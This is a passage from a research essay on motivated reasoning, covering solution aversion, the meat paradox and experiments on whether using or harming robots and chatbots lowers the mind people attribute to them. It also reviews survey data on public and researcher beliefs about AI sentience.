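Campbell and Kay's experiment on break-ins comes close to the first design because the two articles drew opposite conclusions about gun control. Their climate experiment is stronger because both groups of Republicans read the same warming estimate and should have started with similar views of the climate. Different beliefs about people who propose regulation could still have affected the result. Meat researchers face a related difficulty when they use vegetarians as a control group. Vegetarians' ratings of animals' minds did not fall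 when they read about slaughter. This may show that they had nothing to justify, but they may also have held firm opinions about animals' minds that were hard to change.

Some broad support for the role of motivation comes from Peter Ditto and colleagues, who pooled 51 studies in which liberals and conservatives judged nearly identical information. They report in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that both sides judged information more favorably when it suited their politics. This is good evidence that whatever causes the pattern affects both sides. It doesn't answer Tappin and colleagues, though, because both sides also have prior beliefs, which could produce the same pattern.

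Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a way to remove prior beliefs from the comparison. One of his questions asked Americans for the murder and manslaughter rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. The experiment went as follows:

1. Each participant gave a median guess, one they thought equally likely to be too high or too low.
2. A message then told them that the true answer was higher, or that it was lower.
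3. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants did not know which.
4. They estimated the probability that it came from True News, and accurate estimates improved their chance of winning a bonus.

Suppose a Republican guesses 60 murders per million. She thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below 60, so from her perspective True News and Fake News are equally likely to send the message "higher", and she can't infer the source from the message. A Democrat who guesses 45 is told whether the answer is higher or lower than 45, and he can't infer the source either. Both should therefore trust "higher" and "lower" equally, however much their opinions differ.

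Thaler represents motivated reasoning as an extra term in Bayes' rule:

log new odds = log old odds + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × (m<sub>true</sub> − m<sub>fake</sub>)

The likelihood ratio is the fraction in the earlier formula. The two m terms stand for how attractive the person would find it if the message came from True News or from Fake News, and φ is how susceptible the person is to believing what they find attractive. The design makes the likelihood ratio 1, so its logarithm is zero. If people trust welcome messages more than unwelcome ones, the difference must therefore come from the last term.

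On average, the 897 participants who preferred one party rated messages that favoured their party about 62% likely to be true, compared with 53% for messages that did not. The nine political topics included climate change, crime and gun laws, and this gap appeared on eight of them. The gap was wider for stronger partisans, and trust in messages about neutral topics fell in between. A replication a year later gave the same main results.

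Thaler's data also show that trust and motivation can be parts of the same explanation. Participants who made a second guess were more likely to follow a welcome message than an unwelcome one, but the difference almost vanished once he accounted for how much they trusted each message. The motive seems to have changed their beliefs by changing which messages they trusted.

The experiment involved no remedy, so it shows motivated reasoning about climate change and guns but doesn't test solution aversion. It could test this if participants first read about one of two randomly assigned climate policies and then gave a median guess of how much the planet has warmed since 1900. Their guess would already reflect anything they had reasonably inferred from the policy. If those who read about an unwelcome policy were then less inclined to trust a message saying the true figure was higher than their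 guess, inference from the policy could not easily explain their distrust.

In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) used another principle, that the order in which someone learns a set of facts should not affect their conclusion. In their first study, Americans read arguments about a ballot proposition and learned which party's supporters backed it. The endorsement influenced voting intentions more than twice as much as a favourable argument did, but it made no difference whether people saw it before or after the arguments. The lack of an order effect suggests that people used the endorsement as information, although researchers in many experiments would have taken its influence as a sign of partisan bias.

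In the second study, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. When they learned their side only after reading the facts, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%, so knowing their side beforehand evidently changed how they took in the facts.

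The null result for party endorsements seems at odds with Thaler's finding. Little and Nunnari mainly asked how people would vote, while Thaler asked about facts and used abstract messages unlike ordinary political information. Both experiments still give better evidence about motivation than comparing how Republicans and Democrats interpret the same article.

### Answers as a show of loyalty

People may also say things they do not believe. Druckman and McGrath point out that respondents can treat a question about what is true as a question about which policy they support. Respondents who expect the survey to influence politicians also have a reason to exaggerate. A Republican who has just read a speech calling for emissions limits might deny that humans are warming the planet in order to oppose the limits. Random assignment does not rule this out, because the speech changes which policy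 respondents may think their answer supports.

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) tested how much of the partisan gap depends on such answers by paying some participants for being correct. Small payments cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans by more than half. In a second experiment, they also offered a smaller payment for answering "don't know", and the gap shrank by about 80%. The second payment matters because people paid only for correct answers will guess when they have no idea, possibly in their party's favour.

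Other researchers have found smaller reductions. According to PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, the political scientist Matthew Graham re-examined 44 studies with 242 survey questions and attributed about a quarter of the measured bias to people reporting more partisan beliefs than they hold. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) describes a study by Peterson and colleagues in which payment narrowed the divide only slightly and did not affect which news sources people chose.

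If paying people for accurate answers narrows the gap between parties, the unpaid answers may have been insincere, or they may have come from motivated reasoning. Many people have no ready answer to a question about unemployment or temperature, and work one out on the spot. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review of this research, discusses the possibility that they do so in a way that suits their party, which it calls congenial inference. This is motivated reasoning, and money for accuracy could reduce it by making people think more carefully. *Expressive Survey Responding* goes further, arguing that the evidence for insincere answers is limited and that paid answers may reveal less about the commitments that guide people's political behaviour.

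Thaler's participants had money at stake, and he also had a second check for answers given out of party loyalty. Someone who only wanted to support their party could do so with their first guess, and would have no reason to move it further in the party's favour after an uninformative message. Participants were still more likely to revise their guesses in their party's favour than against it.

Neither Campbell and Kay nor the meat researchers paid participants for accuracy. This would be difficult in the meat studies, because there is no established correct answer to how well a cow plans. Researchers could instead pay participants for predicting the average rating given by specialists in animal behaviour. This would also help with insincere answers given for less political reasons. For example, a student about to eat roast beef in front of an experimenter might claim that cows feel little,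 without believing it, to seem less callous.

### Diets that follow beliefs

People may avoid eating animals they already think have complex minds, which would also explain the survey results from meat eaters and vegetarians. This certainly happens to some extent. When Piazza and Loughnan told people that an invented species was clever, far more of them voted against hunting it for food. That is a reasonable response to information about an animal's mind, and over a lifetime such responses would produce the observed correlation between diet and mind attribution even without any mind denial.

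Campbell and Kay's climate survey is open to the same objection. Experiments avoid it, and those on slaughter suggest that reminding people of slaughter explains only part of the difference between meat eaters' and vegetarians' ratings of animals' minds. In Bastian and colleagues' study of grazing and slaughter, the reminder lowered meat eaters' ratings by 0.22 points. Vegetarians rated the grazing animal 0.76 points higher than meat eaters did. Years of small adjustments might explain the rest of the difference, but so might the fact that people who think highly of cows' minds are more likely to become vegetarian.

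Reading that people eat an animal can also be evidence about its mind. If people mostly eat animals with simpler minds, an American who learns that villagers in Papua New Guinea cook tree kangaroos has some reason to think that tree kangaroos have simple minds. The inference is weak, but participants knew very little else about the animal. This inference cannot explain the results for cows and sheep, because everyone already knew that people eat them.

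The experiments on cows and sheep have a different weakness. Participants gave ratings both before and after reading about slaughter, so many could have guessed that the researchers were interested in its effect, and some may have tried to give the result the researchers wanted. Psychologists call this a demand effect. The replication by Jacobs and colleagues, with 959 participants, used the same procedure, so it shows that the result is repeatable but does not rule out a demand effect.

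Demand probably doesn't explain everything. The result the researchers wanted was not obvious, since a reminder of slaughter might just as well have been meant to arouse sympathy. Vegetarians followed the same procedure and did not lower their ratings. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, a text about slaughter barely changed people's ratings, although its purpose was no harder to guess. The experiment with roast meat and apples hid its purpose better, because the researchers presented the first rating as part of a separate pilot study and each student knew only what they expected to eat.

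The explanations that remain open differ from one study to the next.

| Study | Explanations it largely rules out | Explanations it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Climate speeches | Reverse causation, prior beliefs about the climate | Distrust of the speaker, loyal answers |
| Break-ins and gun control | Reverse causation | Different information about violence, prior beliefs about guns, loyal answers |
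| COVID-19 and regulation | Reverse causation, inferring a severe problem from a severe remedy | Distrust of regulators, loyal answers |
| Trust in news (Thaler) | Prior beliefs, informative messages, most loyal answers | No remedy tested |
| Ratings of 32 animals | None of them | Reverse causation |
| Tree kangaroo | Reverse causation | Inference from what people eat, attention to food |
| Grazing or slaughter | Reverse causation, new facts about the species | Demand effects, attention to food |
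| Roast meat or apples | Reverse causation, prior beliefs, new facts about the species | Attention to taste, wanting to look good, some demand effects |

### A cost with no information attached

The roast meat experiment separates motivated denial from reasonable inference well because it varied only what students expected to eat. Being told to expect beef instead of apples gives a student no information about cows. Whatever the students' prior beliefs or trust in scientists or farmers, reasonable inference should therefore lead both groups to rate the cow the same on average.

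In the decision rule, this means changing C, the cost to the person, without changing anything that bears on p or H. Merola similarly argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that a test in political research can succeed only if the experimenter manipulates the motive itself, and that earlier studies have not done so cleanly.

A comparable test of solution aversion might use a water sample. Each participant would first toss a coin to decide whether they must spend the afternoon scrubbing tanks if the water is contaminated. They would see that the coin has nothing to do with the water. Everyone would then read the same laboratory notes and estimate the probability of contamination, and they would be paid for accuracy. The chore would depend on whether the water was actually contaminated and not on anyone's estimate, so nobody could escape it by lying. If those facing the chore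 gave lower estimates on average, they would be doubting the contamination because of its remedy.

In this design, people who expect to eat beef may think about its flavour more than people who expect apples, and Bratanova and colleagues' results suggest that thinking of an animal as food can lower ratings without any wish to excuse oneself. Researchers could tell a third group that they will carve and serve the beef but not eat it. If only the eaters' ratings fell, attention to food would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers could address demand effects with Little and Nunnari's method, telling some participants about the meal before they read facts about cattle and others afterwards. Both groups would end up with the same facts, meal and clues to the study's purpose, so a difference between them would point to how they processed the facts.

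A coin flip can decide who gets a chore or a meal but not who believes in free markets, so the design would test whether personal burdens lower people's credence, whereas Campbell's account of solution aversion is mainly about remedies that offend people's values. The adapted form of Thaler's experiment suits that version better, because it leaves people's values as they are and removes the information from the message.

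## Experiments on whether using or harming AI changes the mind people see in it

Researchers have begun to adapt the meat experiments to machines. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) modelled one experiment in *Anti-Robot Speciesism* on the comparison between grazing animals and animals bound for slaughter, using robots instead of cows and sheep. Another group paid people small sums to harm a chatbot. Both experiments are relevant to mind denial, but neither isolates it.

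### Robots in radioactive mines

De Freitas and colleagues recruited 600 people online for Study 6 of their paper, which they preregistered. All participants imagined that humans had built a robot indistinguishable from a human "both physically and mentally", and watched a video in which a lifelike avatar introduced itself as such a robot. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, which differed in what else they read:

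- nothing more
- that people send the robots to places too hazardous for humans, such as radioactive mines, where radiation damages them and leads to an early and inevitable death
- that the robots work for a long time but, like humans, wear out and eventually die

Participants then rated how much they agreed, from 0 to 100, that the robot could understand when it was being harmed, grasp the existential significance of wear and tear in its body, and contemplate its own existence and well-being. The average of the three ratings measured the robot's perceived ability to comprehend harm. Four other statements measured moral concern, including that it would be wrong to harm the robot intentionally if this could be avoided.

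| What participants read about the robots | Ability to comprehend harm (0 to 100) | Moral concern (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 47.2 | 51.1 |
| They wear out naturally | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| They die working in mines | 40.1 | 35.3 |

People who read about the mines rated the robots as less able to comprehend harm than the control group did (d = 0.25, p = .022) or the natural wear group did (d = 0.30, p = .006). Merely mentioning a robot's death did not lower the ratings, as the natural wear group shows. Calculated the same way, using the spread of people's ratings, the drop for animals bound for slaughter was 0.26 in the original experiment and 0.15 in the large replication, so the robot effect is similar or slightly larger. The robot estimate is imprecise, however, because the gap with the control group was 7 points with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 13.

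Moral concern fell much further (d = 0.57 and 0.50). De Freitas and colleagues estimate that lower ratings of the robots' minds accounted for 4.2 points of the 15.8-point gap between the mine and control groups (27%), and 5.0 points of the 14.2-point gap between the mine and natural wear groups (35%). This estimate assumes that seeing less mind in the robots reduces moral concern for them, but people who are generally cool towards robots may rate both low.

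Most of the drop in concern therefore had little to do with what people thought the robots could comprehend. Robots that work in a radioactive mine spare human miners from radiation, and a reader could think this justifies losing a robot that fully understands its situation. Similarly, the pork eaters in Piazza and Loughnan's research accepted that pigs were clever but gave that fact little weight.

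### A motive or a clue

Participants in Study 6 did not own the robots, send them into the mines or gain anything from the mining. They were in much the same position as the Americans who read about villagers cooking tree kangaroos, so any motive they had to excuse the practice must have been weak. De Freitas and colleagues explain the result as an attempt to reduce cognitive dissonance, but they did not measure discomfort.

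Participants may also have inferred something about the robots from their use in the mines. A sensible engineer would not give a machine built for lethal work the ability to dread its own destruction. The paper elsewhere describes the robots as designed for such work, but participants read only that people "sent" them to the mines. Even that is a clue, because the owners presumably know what their robots are like and might hesitate to send them if the robots understood what was happening to them.

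It would not take much of an inference to produce the observed drop. Suppose the ratings were credences, so that the control group's average was a credence of 0.47. Suppose also that a reader thinks people would be three quarters as likely to send robots to the mines if the robots could comprehend harm as they would be if the robots could not. Bayes' rule gives

new odds = (0.47 / 0.53) × 0.75 = 0.67

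which is a credence of 0.40, the same as the mine group's average. Agreement ratings are not really credences, so this doesn't show that participants reasoned this way. It does show that a mild and reasonable suspicion would be enough.

De Freitas and colleagues tried to prevent such inferences by stating that the robots were mentally indistinguishable from humans. Participants evidently did not fully accept this, since the control group's average rating was below the midpoint of the scale. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, describes a similar result from his work with Carter Allen. People attributed only about half as much sentience to a "digital human" as to a biological one, despite reading that the two had exactly the same capacities for experience. If readers doubt what an experimenter tells them about a machine's mind, they will look for evidence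 elsewhere in the story, and the mines are an obvious source.

A lottery would remove this clue. Participants could read that a factory built a single batch of identical robots, then drew lots to decide which would work in a museum and which in a mine. The robots' jobs would be unrelated to how they were made, so a lower rating for those in the mine would be harder to explain as an inference from their job. To add a motive, researchers could tell some participants that the mine's profits would pay for their bonus.

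The exclusions may also have biased the comparison between groups. After the ratings, participants had to show that they had understood their scenario, and the researchers excluded the 81 who failed, leaving 519. Random assignment makes groups comparable only if researchers keep everyone they assigned. If a story about radioactive mines is easier to remember than no story, the check would have removed different kinds of people from different groups.

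This probably did not cause the whole effect. If each group lost 27 people, the missing mine readers would have had to rate the robots about 46 points higher than the missing control readers to cancel the gap. But a difference of about 4 points in that direction would have been enough to raise the p-value for the comparison with the control group above .05. De Freitas and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers can check this.

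Finally, Study 6 did not measure sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. None of its three statements mentions pain, fear or feeling. A person could believe that a robot registers damage and understands what it means for its future but feels nothing, or that it feels pain but cannot reflect on its existence. The result is therefore evidence about one kind of mind attribution, and may not apply to the kind that matters most in debates about suffering.

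### Flesh and silicon

Two of the paper's other experiments measured perceived consciousness more directly, without mentioning harsh use. In Study 2, 301 people read about an employee at a pharmacy. Two groups saw the same photograph of a woman, but one read that she was human and the other that she was an advanced robot. On a scale from 0 to 10 for having consciousness and a soul, the human averaged 8.60 and the robot 1.68. A third group saw a real robot that looked less human and gave it an average rating of 0.90.

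Study 3, with 201 participants, linked this denial to whether people thought of the shop worker in the picture as a living organism. Those who did also credited it with more consciousness, soul, empathy and ability to experience meaning. The supposed robot averaged 1.72 on those qualities, and the human averaged 7.01.

De Freitas and colleagues interpret this as favouritism towards one's own species. But someone who sincerely believes that consciousness requires a living body would give the same answers without wanting to favour humans. That belief is not eccentric, since only 33% of philosophers in a survey cited by Caviola endorsed functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of.

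Learning that the figure in the photograph was a robot lowered ratings by about 7 points out of 10, while learning that robots die in mines lowered them by only about 7 points out of 100. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but people's denial of mind to robots seems mostly unrelated to how robots are used.

### Five cents a round

Carter Allen, Lucius Caviola and Joshua Lewis developed the AI Harm Game to find out how people treat an AI when kindness costs them money. *Moral Concern for AI* reports the results for 498 Americans who played it with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

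Caviola described the procedure in *A Future with Digital Minds?*, a PRISM podcast interview. Participants first chatted with the AI, which the researchers had instructed to claim that it was conscious and could suffer. In each of three rounds, they then chose between two buttons. If they pressed "Harm", they earned an extra five cents and the AI vividly described pain and pleaded with them to stop. If they pressed the other button, they earned nothing extra and the AI expressed gratitude. The researchers told participants that experts could not rule out that the AI might really suffer.

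On average, participants harmed the AI in 1.4 of the three rounds, giving up about eight of the fifteen cents on offer. They became less willing to harm it in later rounds. Yet according to Caviola, most ratings of its capacity for suffering were at or close to zero both before and after the game, though they rose slightly by the end. In an earlier version with GPT-4, which he reports in his review, the average rating rose from 9.5 to 15.1 out of 100, and people harmed the AI in about 1.8 rounds.

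When asked why they had held back, many participants said that harming the AI was "just wrong" or a sign of bad character. Caviola and his colleagues also ran a version in which participants learned that the AI's replies had been written in advance, so their choice only determined which text they read. These participants were entirely willing to press "Harm" and had a weaker sense of having interacted with someone. Reluctance seems to have depended more on that sense than on a belief that the AI could suffer.

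This makes the game a poor test of mind denial. Meat eaters face a conflict because most of them think cows can suffer. A player who rates the AI's capacity to suffer at zero has no such belief to revise and can't go lower on the scale. If pressing "Harm" makes him feel cruel, he can't ease that feeling by deciding that the AI suffers less.

The slight rise in ratings is also weak evidence against mind denial. Players read emotional messages from the AI in every round, which may have raised ratings, and harming it could still have kept some people's ratings lower than they would otherwise have been. The decline in harming over the rounds is slightly stronger evidence. If people justified their first harmful choice by attributing less of a mind to the AI, the next one should have been easier. On average it was not, though a minority may have become more willing to harm the AI.

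### The people who press the button

The averages that Caviola and his colleagues have reported combine people who harmed the AI often with people who seldom did, so they do not show whether people who harmed it more saw less mind in it. The next step is to compare the two groups, though even a clear difference would not show that harming the AI changed how much mind people saw in it.

Suppose half of 100 players rate the AI's capacity for suffering at 0 before the game and harm it in every round. The other half rate it at 20 and never harm it. If nobody's rating changes during the game, the players who harmed the AI will still rate it 20 points lower than the others at the end. Harming it did not cause this difference, because they chose to harm it when they already thought it could not suffer.

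Measuring how much each player's rating changes would solve this problem but not two others. First, players who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were more willing to harm the AI, while women and older people were less willing. People high in psychopathy may also be less moved by pleas for mercy, in which case their ratings would rise less than other people's whatever they chose. Second, the players' choices determined what they read. Those who harmed the AI saw descriptions of agony and those who spared it saw thanks, so the messages could explain any difference in how their ratings changed.

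Researchers could instead vary the payment at random and compare everyone offered a large bonus with everyone offered a small one, including the people who refused. Caviola told PRISM that people were more willing to harm the AI when offered more money, but he did not say whether the money also changed their beliefs.

The experiment would have to be very large. Suppose the bigger bonus raised the average number of harmful choices from 1.4 to 2.0, and each harmful choice lowered a player's rating by 3 points. The groups' average ratings would differ by only 1.8 points. If the standard deviation of the ratings were 20, d would be 0.09, and the researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could improve that chance by recruiting people who already think AI might suffer, since only these people can lower their ratings by much.

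Alternatively, the researchers could randomly assign each player a button to press. Removing the choice may not spoil the test, since reminding participants that they were free to choose made no significant difference in the replication by Vaidis and colleagues.

### Harm and conflict that raise mind attribution

Harm can also make people see more mind in a machine. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) describes four experiments by Ward and colleagues (2013) in which people who saw someone intentionally harm a robot, a corpse or a patient in a vegetative state attributed more mind to the victim. The result with the mines was the opposite, though the participants in both cases were only onlookers.

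One possible reason is that deliberate cruelty looks wrong, and people who see a wrong look for a victim. De Freitas and colleagues' story presented the harm as a side effect of useful work, which may not prompt people to look for one. Nobody seems to have tested this by telling some participants that a robot's damage came from sabotage and others that the same damage came from mining. If this explanation is right, how people view the harm would affect how much mind they see in the robot more than the amount of harm does.

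In *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, Baker, Li and colleagues (2024) found in two experiments that people who reported more dissonance attributed more mind to a robot, so dissonance doesn't always lower mind attribution. In the first experiment, 122 people recruited in the United States wrote a few sentences on why someone might or might not believe in God, then watched a 34-second video of an actress with a robot whose behaviour was ambiguous.

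This does not contradict the research on meat, because Baker and colleagues use "dissonance" differently, to mean an awareness that ideas conflict with one another or with experience. Similar work had measured it by asking, for example, whether people would change some of their answers if they could, which seems closer to uncertainty than guilt. Nobody in the experiments had used or harmed the robot, so they had nothing to excuse by seeing less mind in it. The experiments also measured each person's dissonance rather than manipulating it, so people who were unsure what to make of the robot may have scored higher on both measures.

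Baker and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result. Participants worked beside a real robot in a simulated hazardous materials emergency, and those who felt more dissonance were less inclined to attribute intentions to computers. The robot could not perceive its surroundings, so participants had to report what they saw for it, which may have shown them how little it could do. People who are puzzled by a machine can come to see either more or less of a mind in it, depending on what they observe.

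### Scepticism at no cost

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied how much people would have to give up to protect an AI and then measured how much mind they attributed to it. The closest experiment is the Harm Game with larger payments, which varied the reward for harming an AI. Most recent experiments vary the AI instead. For example, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) randomly assigned 256 people to read about an AI with or without sentience, then measured how they thought people should treat it. This tests whether beliefs about a mind affect moral concern, whereas in mind denial, using or harming something leads people to see less mind in it.

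Ali Ladak and Lucius Caviola's *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* (earlier titled *Digital sentience skepticism*) reports five preregistered experiments with 3,455 participants. In the main experiment, which Caviola described to PRISM, a representative sample of more than 1,000 Americans imagined living in the year 2100 and having a video call with a warm, slightly shy new colleague called Emma. They then learned that Emma was an AI and rated, from 0 to 100, the extent to which she had real feelings. They also rated ChatGPT, an ant, a chimpanzee and a human.

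Emma scored only slightly higher than ChatGPT, which averaged about 10, and far below the ant, which averaged about 45. Other groups read increasingly persuasive versions, which added, one after another, a consensus among experts that Emma was conscious, a year of daily contact and a strong emotional bond, an exact digital copy of a human brain, and a lifelike robotic body. With all of these, Emma scored about the same as the ant. She scored higher than the ant only in a sixth version, in which she was a childhood friend and surgeons had gradually replaced her neurons with chips. Even then, her score was closer to the ant's than to the chimpanzee's.

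None of the six versions mentioned anything participants would have to give up if Emma had feelings, yet participants were still sceptical. Low ratings of AI minds are therefore not in themselves evidence of mind denial. Participants could still have had a vaguer motive, such as wanting humans to remain special, but the experiment did not vary that either.

Participants also disagreed more widely than the averages show. Caviola said that many gave quite high ratings and many others stayed close to zero in every version. The effect of having something to lose would be easiest to detect in the first group. In his review, Caviola cites the research on meat and suggests that people may resist the idea of AI sentience because they fear what it would commit them to. He offers this as a possibility for others to study.

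A direct test could adapt the coin-toss design proposed for the water sample. Participants would talk to an AI and learn that a panel of consciousness researchers was going to judge whether it might be able to suffer. Half of them, chosen at random, would lose part of their bonus to pay for the AI's protection if the panel said yes. For the other half, somebody else would pay. Everyone would then estimate the probability of a yes and be rewarded for accuracy. Lower estimates from the people who might have to pay would be good evidence that the cost had affected their beliefs.

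Some people instead have a motive to believe that AI is conscious. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that a wish for comfort or companionship can keep users believing that a chatbot is conscious despite evidence against it, and that developers may have a commercial interest in that belief. If users of companion chatbots took part in the experiment with the panel, a threat to their bonus might lower their estimates less than other people's, because they would also have something to lose if the answer were no.

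## What the findings predict when precautions for AI are costly

Precautions against AI suffering could range from modest checks on how developers train their systems to legal rights for AI or a ban on building it. If people respond to these precautions as they seem to respond to climate regulation and meat, the more demanding ones should make them think AI is less likely to be sentient. This is only an extrapolation so far. Solution aversion and the meat paradox also lead to different predictions, so one prediction could fail while the other holds.

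### Legal rights and bans

Solution aversion predicts that people will think AI sentience less likely after reading about a remedy they dislike. The drop should be largest among people whose values conflict with the remedy, as it was among strong supporters of free markets in Campbell and Kay's air pollution experiment.

Whose credence in AI sentience falls should depend on the remedy they read about. Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that 69% of Americans in a November 2026 survey of 1,344 adults supported a ban on creating sentient AI. Gault's *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (2026) reports that only 31% supported legal rights for AI. Reading about legal rights should therefore lower credence among a large part of the population. Reading about a ban should lower it mainly among the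 minority who oppose one, such as people who work in AI or object to government limits on technology, and might raise it among the ban's supporters.

The prediction would fail if opponents of legal rights gave the same probability of sentience whether the remedy was legal rights or a precaution that was easy to adopt. It would also be weakened if supporters of legal rights lowered their estimates as much as opponents did, because a conflict with their values could not explain the supporters' change. A drop in moral concern alone would not confirm the prediction, since a person can consistently think that AI may be sentient and still refuse to give it rights.

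Opinion since 2021 looks more like that kind of refusal than disbelief. Between 2021 and 2026, the share of Americans who agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect fell from 75% to 64%, and support for welfare standards fell from 59% to 51%. The share who thought some existing AI was sentient hardly changed, from 18% to 17%, and with samples of this size a true fall of more than about four points is unlikely. This is only weak evidence against solution aversion, because chatbots meanwhile became far more fluent, which could have raised belief and hidden a fall caused by solution aversion.

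### Users, developers and reminders of harm

The meat paradox concerns what people already do. It predicts that heavy users of AI, and people whose income depends on it, will attribute less mind to AI than others do. Reminding them that their use may harm AI should widen the gap, just as meat eaters, but not vegetarians, lowered their ratings of animals' minds after reading about slaughter.

A survey can't show whether dependence lowers mind attribution, because people who regard chatbots as mindless tools may feel freer to use them. Researchers can test this better by randomly assigning who sees a reminder of harm. The prediction would fail if the reminder left heavy users' mind ratings unchanged, or lowered non-users' ratings as much as heavy users'.

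Changes over time are hard to interpret too. Sentience Institute found that Americans saw more emotion in AI in 2023 than in 2021, but by 2026 their ratings had fallen back to the 2021 level, even though AI use had grown enormously. Dependence could explain the fall, but so could familiarity with chatbots' mistakes, or the resentment over job losses, data centres and "slop" that Jacy Reese Anthis, one of the researchers, described to Gault.

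AI researchers are a useful group to compare with the public because their careers depend on AI. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They asked about subjective experience, which includes any perceiving or feeling, so it is a little broader than sentience.

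| Median probability that AI with subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| exists now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| will exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| will exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| will never exist | 10% | 25% |

Researchers put less weight on "never" than the public did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if dependence on AI made people dismissive of AI minds in general. But someone who wants to excuse their present work has a reason to deny minds to the systems they are building now, not to those of 2100, and researchers did give lower estimates for current systems. They averaged 12.5%, compared with 16.3% for the public, a d of about 0.16.

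Expertise explains the gap between researchers and the public at least as well as motive does. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or write a complex book, while most researchers did not, so a chatbot's fluency would give researchers less reason to think it has experiences. A better test of motive would compare researchers whose employers sell AI with equally expert researchers whose employers don't.

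Dreksler and colleagues quote Microsoft's head of AI calling research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". Anthropic, however, describes its own model's moral status as "deeply uncertain", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Both companies depend on AI, so dependence alone cannot explain why their positions differ.

### A ban nobody needed to fear

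Under the decision rule, a biased credence could do damage even when the feared remedy was never worth adopting. Suppose AI suffering would be a harm of H = 1,000, and the evidence supports a credence of 0.10. A ban would prevent all of the harm but cost 200. Its expected benefit is 0.10 × 1,000 = 100, so it is not worth adopting. A modest precaution would prevent half of the harm (r = 0.5) and cost 15. Its expected benefit is 0.10 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 50, so it is well worth adopting.

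Now suppose dread of the ban lowers someone's credence to 0.02. They reject the ban, as they should have done anyway. But the modest precaution now seems to have an expected benefit of 10, so they reject it too and give up a net gain of 35.

A drop in credence from 10% to 2% is slightly larger than we would expect from existing research. In Dreksler and colleagues' public sample, estimates for current AI had a standard deviation of 23.7 percentage points. The plausible effect of solution aversion, a d between 0.1 and 0.3, would therefore lower estimates by about 2.4 to 7.1 points. Starting from 10%, the largest drop would leave a credence of 2.9%, just under the 3% needed to justify the precaution. A precaution costing 40 needs a credence of 8%, so even the smallest drop would leave it unjustified. The conversion is rough, because many people's estimates are already near zero and have little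 room to fall.

The example also assumes that people act on small probabilities. Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The median answers were 67% for the public and 65% for researchers. Anyone who applied either threshold to the modest precaution would reject it whether their credence was 0.10 or 0.02, so a biased credence would not change their decision. A 65% threshold would make sense only if the precaution cost 325.

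### Cattle and chatbots

Scientists disagree far more about consciousness in AI than in cattle. Birch's (2025) philosophical dialogue *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* observes that scientists now find consciousness in vertebrates less controversial than they once did. They have no agreed theory to apply to AI, and Comșa (2026) argues in *AI and Consciousness* that this makes the question currently intractable, since one theory can count a system as conscious while another counts it as unconscious. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) describes a review by neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers that found no strong candidate for consciousness among existing systems. However, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents may already be conscious if global workspace theory, one of the leading theories, is correct.

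Because the evidence about AI sentience is unsettled, a low credence in it is not a sign of bias. It would be harder to justify thinking it very unlikely that cows can suffer. But unsettled evidence also makes it easier for people to believe what they want. Kunda argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a respectable case for it, and respectable theories of consciousness support a wide range of conclusions about AI. The bias could therefore be larger for AI than for cattle, and harder to detect.

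The public's answers also vary between surveys. Lucius Caviola told PRISM that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible in principle, yet the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey gave a median probability of 60% that it will exist by 2100. In the same survey, only 31% of the public agreed with government bans on AI with subjective experience, less than half the share that supported a ban in Sentience Institute's 2026 poll. The wording, the answer options and the year all differed. If opinions depend this much on the question, we can learn little about people's motives by comparing figures from separate surveys.

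Another difference is that people know a cow has to die for beef. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter sees no victim, and may suppose that a sentient chatbot would enjoy the work. Users who don't believe they are doing harm have no conflict to reduce, so reminding them would require explaining what the harm might be.

Chatbots also produce statements about their own minds. When Comșa asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash in March 2026 whether it was conscious, its answer began "The short answer? No." She thinks such answers very likely result from how developers train the models. Heavy users presumably see more of these denials than other people do, and believing the denials could lead them to attribute less mind to AI.

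Finally, many people find the idea of sentient AI frightening in itself. Gault reports that more than 82% of Americans expect sentient machines to be harmful to humans, up from 69% in 2021. This fear may lead people to doubt that AI is sentient, regardless of the remedy. That would be wishful thinking about a threat, as in the experiments with electric shocks, rather than solution aversion. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to keep the danger the same and change only the remedy.

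### Reasons to see more mind

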